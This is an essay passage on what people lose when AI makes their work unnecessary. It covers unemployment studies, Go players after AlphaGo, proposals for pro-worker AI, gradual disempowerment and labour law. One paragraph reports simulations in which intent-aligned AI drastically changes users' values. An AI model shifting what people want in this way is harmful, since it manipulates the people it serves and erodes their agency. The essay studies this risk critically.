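The classic study of unemployment comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory closed in 1929 and 1930. When Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel arrived with their team in 1931, about three-quarters of the 478 families had no one in work. The researchers interviewed people, collected records of how they spent their days, and secretly timed them as they walked down the main street. The villagers had much more free time but did less with it. Library loans fell by about half between 1929 and 1931, even though the library had stopped charging for them. Men walked slowly, stopped often, and struggled to say what they had done all morning.

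The women of Marienthal walked faster than the men and stopped less often, because they still had households to run. Jahoda and her colleagues remarked that the women were unpaid rather than unemployed. This fits the idea that people need to be needed, whether or not anyone pays them. But the village was also very poor, and families with less money tended to have lower morale. Families the researchers called "unbroken" had 34 schillings a month for each adult or the equivalent in children, while "apathetic" families had 19. The study therefore can't show how the villagers would have felt with full pay and no work.

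In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) separated the effects of work from those of income. They randomly divided 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, aged 18 to 45, into three groups. They offered one group paid work on a survey, gave another weekly cash of equal value, and used the third as a control. The refugees could not legally take formal jobs there, and many had nothing to do.

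Work raised the refugees' psychosocial well-being substantially more than the cash did. In an earlier version of the paper, Hussam and colleagues reported that cash alone did not improve it, although each weekly payment was more than twice what recipients had in savings at the start. They found the benefits mainly among men, perhaps for the same reason as in Marienthal. Sixty-six percent of the people with jobs were willing to keep working temporarily without pay, which is the result hardest to explain by money.

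This is strong evidence that work can be good for people apart from the pay, but weaker evidence that being needed is the reason. The job also gave the refugees a routine, a reason to go out, and probably some standing among their neighbours. To find out whether being needed mattered, researchers could give two groups the same survey work and truthfully tell one of them that nobody would use the answers. If both groups benefited equally, a good hobby might replace a job, but if only the group doing useful work benefited, a hobby would not be enough.

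People seem to need little paid work to get its mental health benefit. Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues (2019) used a British survey that followed more than 70,000 people of working age between 2009 and 2018. When people who had not been working took jobs of up to eight hours a week, their risk of mental health problems fell by about 30 percent on average, and longer hours brought no clear further benefit. Men's life satisfaction also rose with up to eight hours of work, though women's did not rise much until about 20. Some people may have started working because they already felt better, so work may not explain the whole drop in risk. But if the finding is roughly right, Keynes's 15-hour week would be long enough to protect most people's mental health, and societies could share out a shrinking amount of work instead of leaving some people with none.

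A German study suggests that other people's expectations matter as much as activity. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) followed people in a long-running national survey as they retired. People who retired from jobs were about as satisfied with their lives afterwards as before. People who retired from unemployment became substantially more satisfied, although they were not working before or after. Hetschko and his colleagues explain this by identity, arguing that an unemployed man of 62 is failing to do what others expect of him and that nobody expects a pensioner to work.

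The German result counts against the idea that unemployed people suffer mainly because nobody needs them, since retirement doesn't make anyone more needed. Some of the relief may come from a secure pension or from no longer having to apply for jobs. Even so, a good part of the misery of unemployment is probably shame. People who lost their work to AI along with everyone else might feel less of it.

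### Go after AlphaGo

Professional Go players have lived with superhuman AI for about ten years, longer than almost any other profession. Lee Sedol lost to AlphaGo four games to one and retired in 2019, saying that even if he became the best human player, he would not be at the top. In Yeon's *I Too Lost My Job to AI* (2026), an interview for a Korean newspaper, he calls himself the first person to lose his job to AI. He had learned Go as an art with no correct answers, and he found that players were now, in effect, studying with an answer sheet. He had wanted to advance the game and inspire others by showing them the way. Once his task was to understand AI and follow it, he felt being a Go player had lost its meaning.

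Lee still had fans and opponents, and he could have kept earning a living from Go, but he lost his place at the front of the game, where others depended on him for new ideas. This loss is close to what Danaher and Nyholm describe, and AI caused it without taking his job in the economic sense. Since retiring, he has written books, taught at a university and designed board games, but he told Yeon that he is still looking for his main occupation.

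The professional Go players who stayed got better. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, used a superhuman Go program to judge the quality of more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. After such programs arrived, players made better decisions and more often played previously unrecorded moves. *AI makes humans better*, a summary of the study on a Go forum, reports that 62 percent of games contained innovative strategies in 2016 and 88 percent in 2018. It adds that players learned some of these from AI but also found strong new moves of their own.

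Later reporting is less favourable. According to AI Productivity's *A Decade After AlphaGo, Professional Go Players Train by Mimicking AI Moves*, which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, players now train by copying the programs' choices as closely as they can, and their openings have become more alike. Both accounts may be true, since a move never played before 2018 can be part of everyone's preparation by 2026. Players can also improve by studying the answer sheet that Lee disliked, and Shin and colleagues measured how well people played, not how much playing meant to them.

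AI also changed how players need one another. A commenter on *How Go players disempower themselves to AI* recalls that social and cultural exchange among players at their Go school suffered when people turned to AI. The programs' strength made them worse partners for playing and reviewing games, because they could not talk about the game as a person would. This is one person's recollection, but it describes a loss that measurements of playing strength would miss. Strong players who went over games with beginners were needed even if they weren't the best in the world.

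Many people still find Go worth the effort. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* reports that in July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a series against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Jeong's *Ten Years After AlphaGo* (2026) explains that Shin played with a two-stone handicap in his favour and had prepared for more than a month. The win shows that someone can work hard for a result that nobody needs in any practical sense, much as Suits described, though it doesn't show that people can again compete with AI on equal terms. The organisers chose the size of the obstacle, since it would have been too great without the two stones.

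Shin could do this partly because he had opponents, sponsors and an audience that wanted a human being to win. Lee now thinks the human game can continue because each move expresses a player's personality and emotions. The example of Go suggests that some people can keep their purpose after machines surpass them, but Go players are unusual because they had already chosen to spend their lives on a game. Accountants and nurses chose useful work, and may not find it worth doing as a sport.

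### When hardly anyone works

All of these people lived in societies where most adults still worked. Some, including the villagers of Marienthal and the refugees, had few working neighbours, but they had grown up expecting to earn a living and knew that people elsewhere did. We can't tell from their experience how it would feel to live in a society where nobody expected anyone to work.

Being out of work might be easier if everyone else were too. The economist Andrew Clark found in British data that unemployed people were less unhappy when more of the people around them were also out of work. If this pattern held in a society without jobs, much of the shame would disappear. Yet in Marienthal nearly everyone was out of work, and the villagers still lost heart. They were also poor, though, and had no reason to think of their idleness as normal.

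It might also be harder, because people without jobs today are still needed for many other things. A retired woman in Munich may look after her grandchildren while their parents work, drive a neighbour to hospital, and keep the local choir's accounts. She is still useful without a job, so her contentment is evidence about shallow redundancy but not about deep redundancy. If AI did all these things instead, she would be in a situation that none of these studies has observed.

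Keynes's belief that later generations would adapt is hard to test for the same reason. The closest examples are people who grew up with inherited fortunes and servants. They never had to earn a living and could pay others to do most things for them. But they could still run a charity, enter politics or found a company, and other people would depend on what they did.

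## Whether companies and governments can choose AI that needs people

Whether people stay needed depends partly on what companies choose to build and buy, and governments can influence those choices through taxes, laws and their own spending. Several economists think AI could keep human work valuable if developers designed it to help people do new things rather than to copy what they already do. Their critics doubt that anyone can tell these two kinds of AI apart in advance, or that a company could afford to keep its workers if AI alone were cheaper and better.

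### The Turing Trap

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether it could pass for a person in conversation. Brynjolfsson (2022) argues in *The Turing Trap* that too many researchers and companies still aim to imitate people. A machine that does what people already do can replace them, and they lose the power to insist on a share of what it produces. Employers need workers more when a machine lets them do something they couldn't do before. For example, a builder will pay much more for a worker with a bulldozer than for one with a shovel.

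In his account, much of workers' bargaining power comes from what they know. An experienced technician carries her knowledge in her head, so her employer has to pay her for it and often listen to her. Once the company has recorded that knowledge and trained a model on it, the company owns the knowledge. The customer support assistant learned in a similar way from the best workers' replies.

Brynjolfsson accepts that a fully automated economy could share its output widely. But if the owners of the machines later decided to keep more for themselves, people whose work nobody needed would have little to bargain with and would be trapped, unable to improve their position. He compares this to free trade, where economists had proposed that the winners compensate the losers, but the winners broke their side of the bargain as they gained power.

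Researchers like imitation because they know a task is possible if people already do it. Managers like it because they can replace a person with a machine in one task without redesigning the business, and can easily measure the savings. Governments encourage it through taxes. Brynjolfsson imagines two companies that each make a billion dollars in profit, one with a thousand employees and one with none. Both may owe the same corporate tax, but the first also pays payroll taxes, and its employees pay tax on their wages. The IMF (2021) published an estimate that the American tax rate on investment in software and equipment had fallen from about 15 percent to less than 5 percent over 20 years.

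Taxing wages more than software can make a company automate when it would otherwise hire. Suppose a job costs $100 in wages or $110 in software before tax. With a 25 percent tax on wages and 5 percent on software, the company would pay $125 for the worker and $115.50 for the software, so it buys the software. If the government taxed both at 25 percent, the software would cost $137.50 and the company would hire the worker.

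Brynjolfsson would therefore tax wages no more heavily than capital, and perhaps less. He also wants governments to pay for training, because a company that trains a worker may lose her to a competitor. He does not want to slow technology down.

He supports this with a thought experiment about ancient Greece. If engineers had automated every job there, people would have had unlimited clay pots and horse-drawn carts, but nothing close to modern living standards or health, because most of what we value came from inventing new things. This is a good argument against using AI only to cut costs, but the machines he imagines can't invent anything. AI that could discover drugs and design products might replace people and create new goods at the same time.

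### Automation tools and collaboration tools

*A Better Way to Think About AI* (Autor and Manyika, 2025) divides tools by whether they need a skilled user. A lift is an automation tool, since passengers don't have to know how it works. A stethoscope is a collaboration tool, because it is useless to someone with no medical training. A lift that often stopped between floors would be unacceptable, but a stethoscope is useful even though it gives the doctor only a little information. AI that is too unreliable to work alone may therefore be valuable to an expert.

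Autor and Manyika's main example is CheXpert, an AI tool that reads chest X-rays. In an experiment at MIT, it did better than two-thirds of radiologists, but showing radiologists its predictions did not improve their performance on average. They often overruled predictions that had high confidence and deferred to uncertain ones. Autor and Manyika blame the tool's design. Its developers built it to read scans as a radiologist would, but without the medical histories and conversations that radiologists also use. Doctors also couldn't discuss disagreements with it, so they could only accept or reject its answer.

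Autor and Manyika find a better model in the heads-up display, which shows flight data in the pilot's line of sight while she flies the plane, so she stays in practice. They report that tail strikes and burst tyres are less common when pilots land with these displays than when they use automatic landing. By contrast, the pilots of an Air France jet had little recent practice in flying by hand when ice blocked its airspeed sensors over the Atlantic in 2009 and the autopilot switched itself off. They misunderstood what was happening and crashed a plane they could have saved.

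These examples support collaboration where a person has to take over when the machine fails. They are weaker evidence for collaborating with machines that rarely fail, and Autor and Manyika agree that it would be silly to collaborate with a lift. In August 2025 they expected AI to fall short of full automation for most of the next decade. Agents can now finish much longer tasks than they could then, but only half the time, which is still far less reliable than a lift.

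### Proposals for pro-worker AI

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They imagine three AI tools for aircraft mechanics. The first guides untrained people through repairs, so airlines no longer have to pay for expertise. The second advises trained mechanics and lets juniors attempt harder repairs, so they may compete with senior mechanics. The third teaches mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a growing field with hardly any experts to displace. Only the third creates new tasks, the one kind of technological change that Acemoglu and colleagues consider unambiguously good for workers.

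They think companies neglect such tools partly because replacing well-paid workers can be profitable even when it is wasteful. Suppose a worker is hard to replace and earns $150 a day, but her next-best job would pay $100. If software can do the same work for $120, the company gains $30 a day by automating and she loses $50, so together they are $20 worse off. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that companies aim automation at tasks where workers earn more than they could elsewhere.

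They suggest nine directions for American policy:

| Proposal | How it could favour pro-worker AI |
|---|---|
| Use public money in health care and education | Government insurance pays 43 percent of health spending, so officials can reward tools that help nurses and teachers do more |
| Hire AI experts in government | Agencies could judge which tools to buy and set goals for them |
| Direct research grants | Scientists would study how AI can improve people's decisions without harming their learning |
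| Hold competitions | Prizes would let developers try several designs before the government backed one |
| Equalise taxes | Companies would lose a tax reason to prefer software to workers |
| Enforce competition law | Start-ups could sell something other than what the largest AI companies want to buy |
| Give workers a voice | Unions could press for limits on untested AI and intrusive monitoring |
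| Protect expertise | Workers would have more control when companies train AI on their work |
| Loosen licensing | Nurses and paralegals with AI could do work now reserved for doctors and lawyers |

Public spending looks like the most practical of these, because it has worked before. After a 2009 law offered hospitals money for adopting electronic records and penalised those that didn't, the share using them rose from about 10 percent to nearly 100 percent within a decade. But a government can more easily check whether a hospital has bought a tool than whether the tool makes its nurses more skilled.

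### Whether anyone can sort good AI from bad

Acemoglu and colleagues give an example of how hard this is. Empowerment Companion, an AI assistant for low-paid cleaners, explains how to remove stains and uses a camera to check the result. Amazon's Flex app assigns work to delivery drivers, monitors them and can dismiss them. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the two apps use much the same technology and say the difference is intention. They admit that employers might eventually find it more profitable to use the cleaners' assistant the way Amazon uses Flex.

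Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) object in *The Turing Transformation* that even a developer who sets out to replace people may end up helping most of them, because automating one worker's skills can augment another's. Digital maps, for example, lowered the pay of London's taxi drivers but let millions of other people drive for Uber and Lyft.

In their model, a job has one task that needs special skill and one that anyone can do. Suppose there is one skilled worker, who earns $200 a day in this job, and two unskilled workers, who earn $80 a day elsewhere. AI then takes over the skilled task. If the costs of the AI and of coordinating the work are right, all three workers can now earn $180 a day. The skilled worker loses $20 and the others gain $100 each. If every worker had already been skilled, the same AI would have helped none of them. It wouldn't be worth using, but the company could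 still threaten to use it when bargaining over pay.

The effect on workers therefore depends on who has which skills, and an engineer can't learn this from the software. But the unskilled workers gain only while AI leaves them the second task. A driver who relies on a map to compete with London cabs would lose her job to a self-driving car, and such cars already operate in some cities.

Gans, in *wtf is pro worker ai*, adds that the definition of pro-worker AI contradicts itself, because a tool that lets more people do expert work may make expertise less valuable. Universal education made scribes' skills less valuable, but people don't consider it bad for workers. He thinks economists should first identify what the market fails to price, as it does with pollution, and says most of the nine proposals aren't clearly connected to any such failure.

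This is a fair criticism of the proposal to encourage competitions, but less so of equal taxes. A tax that makes a company choose the more expensive way to do a job is a clear distortion, and governments can remove it without deciding which machines are good for workers. Loosening licensing fits the definition least, because it would make doctors' expertise less valuable.

### Competition between companies

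A company that keeps people in a process will lose customers if AI alone does the same work better and more cheaply. In Reese (2022), *How to Survive the A.I. Revolution*, Brynjolfsson replies that cutting labour costs is "not where the big payoff is". Amazon succeeded by reinventing how people find and buy books, not by putting robot cashiers in bookshops.

That may be true of a company with a new idea, but most companies sell something their rivals also sell, and once a product exists, somebody can automate its production. Acemoglu and colleagues note that Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery. Few of these jobs needed scarce skills, and automation now threatens many of them.

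Companies may neglect their workers even when helping them would be more profitable. Espinal Maya (2026), in *From Automation to Augmentation*, argues that a company that redesigns its workplace around people bears the whole cost, but others get some of the benefit when workers leave or competitors copy its methods. In his model, a company can get stuck with low-skilled workers and a badly designed workplace, because workers with few skills gain little from a better design, and a bad design gives them little chance to acquire skills.

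Tax reform can correct only a small difference in cost. If the software in the earlier example cost $10 instead of $110, a 25 percent tax would raise its price to $12.50, compared with $125 for the worker. A government that still wanted people in those jobs would have to require employers by law to hire them. A rule that every hospital must employ nurses doesn't put any hospital at a disadvantage against its local rivals. A similar rule for translators would be much harder to enforce, since clients could order translations from abroad.

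### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies even if no AI system set out to take it. In its account, institutions serve people both because voters and customers can make demands and because institutions depend on people to function. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and culture needs people to create it and pass it on.

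AI weakens this dependence one decision at a time. A company replaces its accountants with AI because it is cheaper, and a ministry uses AI to assess benefit claims because it is faster. As wages shrink, governments collect less of their revenue from workers and more from AI companies, and businesses cater more to whoever has money to spend. Each decision may be sensible, and an organisation that refuses to use AI may fall behind those that use it.

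These losses can reinforce one another. Companies that grow rich from AI can pay for lobbying, which makes it harder for voters to regulate them. If AI also produces most of the news and entertainment, it can influence what voters want. Eventually people might formally keep their rights but have little effect on what happens. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in catastrophe if institutions stopped providing even what people need to live.

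Making AI obedient would not solve the problem. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that AI which does what its users intend can also change what they intend. In their simulations, AI drastically changed simulated people's values even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. Real people may resist more, but video recommendations are a familiar example of how such influence could work.

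*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios assume technological progress continues without interruption. That assumption is weak if institutions are supposed to be failing at the same time, because chip factories and power grids need working institutions. A slow decline would also give people time to notice and respond. But they would need to agree on what had gone wrong, which is difficult when each step has made something cheaper or faster.

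### What oil states suggest

In their 2025 essays *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare a future economy run by AI to countries that live off oil. A government funded by oil has less reason to invest in its citizens because it doesn't depend on their work or taxes, and AI could put every government in the same position.

If educating a child costs $10,000 and raises her lifetime earnings by $50,000, a government that taxes earnings at 30 percent gets back $15,000, so it has a financial reason to build schools even if it cares nothing for children. If AI did all the work and education no longer raised anyone's earnings, the government would get nothing back. It would then build schools only if it valued educated citizens for their own sake or if voters made it do so.

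Norway shows that wealth from a resource need not have this effect. It was already a stable democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it saves much of the revenue in a public fund. Pensions are another reason for hope. Democracies spend enormous sums on people who no longer work, partly because those people vote. The law can also preserve a group's power long after its economic importance has declined. Most of Britain's hereditary peers kept their seats in the House of Lords until 1999.

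These examples are encouraging but incomplete. Workers support pensions partly because they expect to retire themselves, and Norway still needs Norwegians to run its ministries and police its streets. Even a dictator with plenty of oil needs soldiers who will obey him, and some dictators have fallen when their soldiers refused to shoot. AI that could do the work of soldiers would remove this limit on a dictator's power.

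Ownership could protect people if enough of them held shares in AI companies, directly or through a public fund. But courts have to enforce ownership, and a government could tax the shares away or empty the fund. People have the best chance of winning such protections while employers still need their work and a strike can still stop production. Kulveit and colleagues similarly recommend limiting AI's influence early and strengthening people's, though they think this would take international coordination.

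### Laws on AI and work

The laws governments had adopted by late 2026 mostly concern how employers treat workers, not whether they employ them. California has banned employers from dismissing a worker solely because an AI system decided to. The European Union's data protection law gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that seriously affect them. Its directive on platform work goes further and requires a human to decide whether to close a worker's account. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Rules like this apply directly to apps that can dismiss a driver without involving a manager.

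These rules can give a worker someone to appeal to and make a person accountable for the decision. They may change little if a manager approves 200 dismissals in ten minutes. They also don't stop a company from deciding that AI can do a whole department's work and then having a manager sign the dismissals. In the American payroll data, the fall in young people's employment came mostly from reduced hiring, which a law about dismissals does not affect.

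Since 2025, New York has asked employers who announce mass layoffs whether automation contributed. The answers could help officials see displacement sooner, but they depend on employers' honesty and leave out companies that stop hiring rather than lay workers off.

Contracts can sometimes protect workers more than laws do. After a strike in 2023, Hollywood's screenwriters won an agreement that bars studios from requiring them to use AI and from treating its output as a writer's work when deciding credit and pay. The agreement protects their income as well as their working conditions, but only at studios that signed it. The writers won it by refusing to do work that the studios still needed.

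US tax policy has moved away from the recommendations of Brynjolfsson and of Acemoglu and colleagues. A July 2025 law permanently lets companies deduct the full cost of most equipment and much of the software they buy in the year of purchase. Companies can also deduct wages immediately, but they still owe payroll tax on them.
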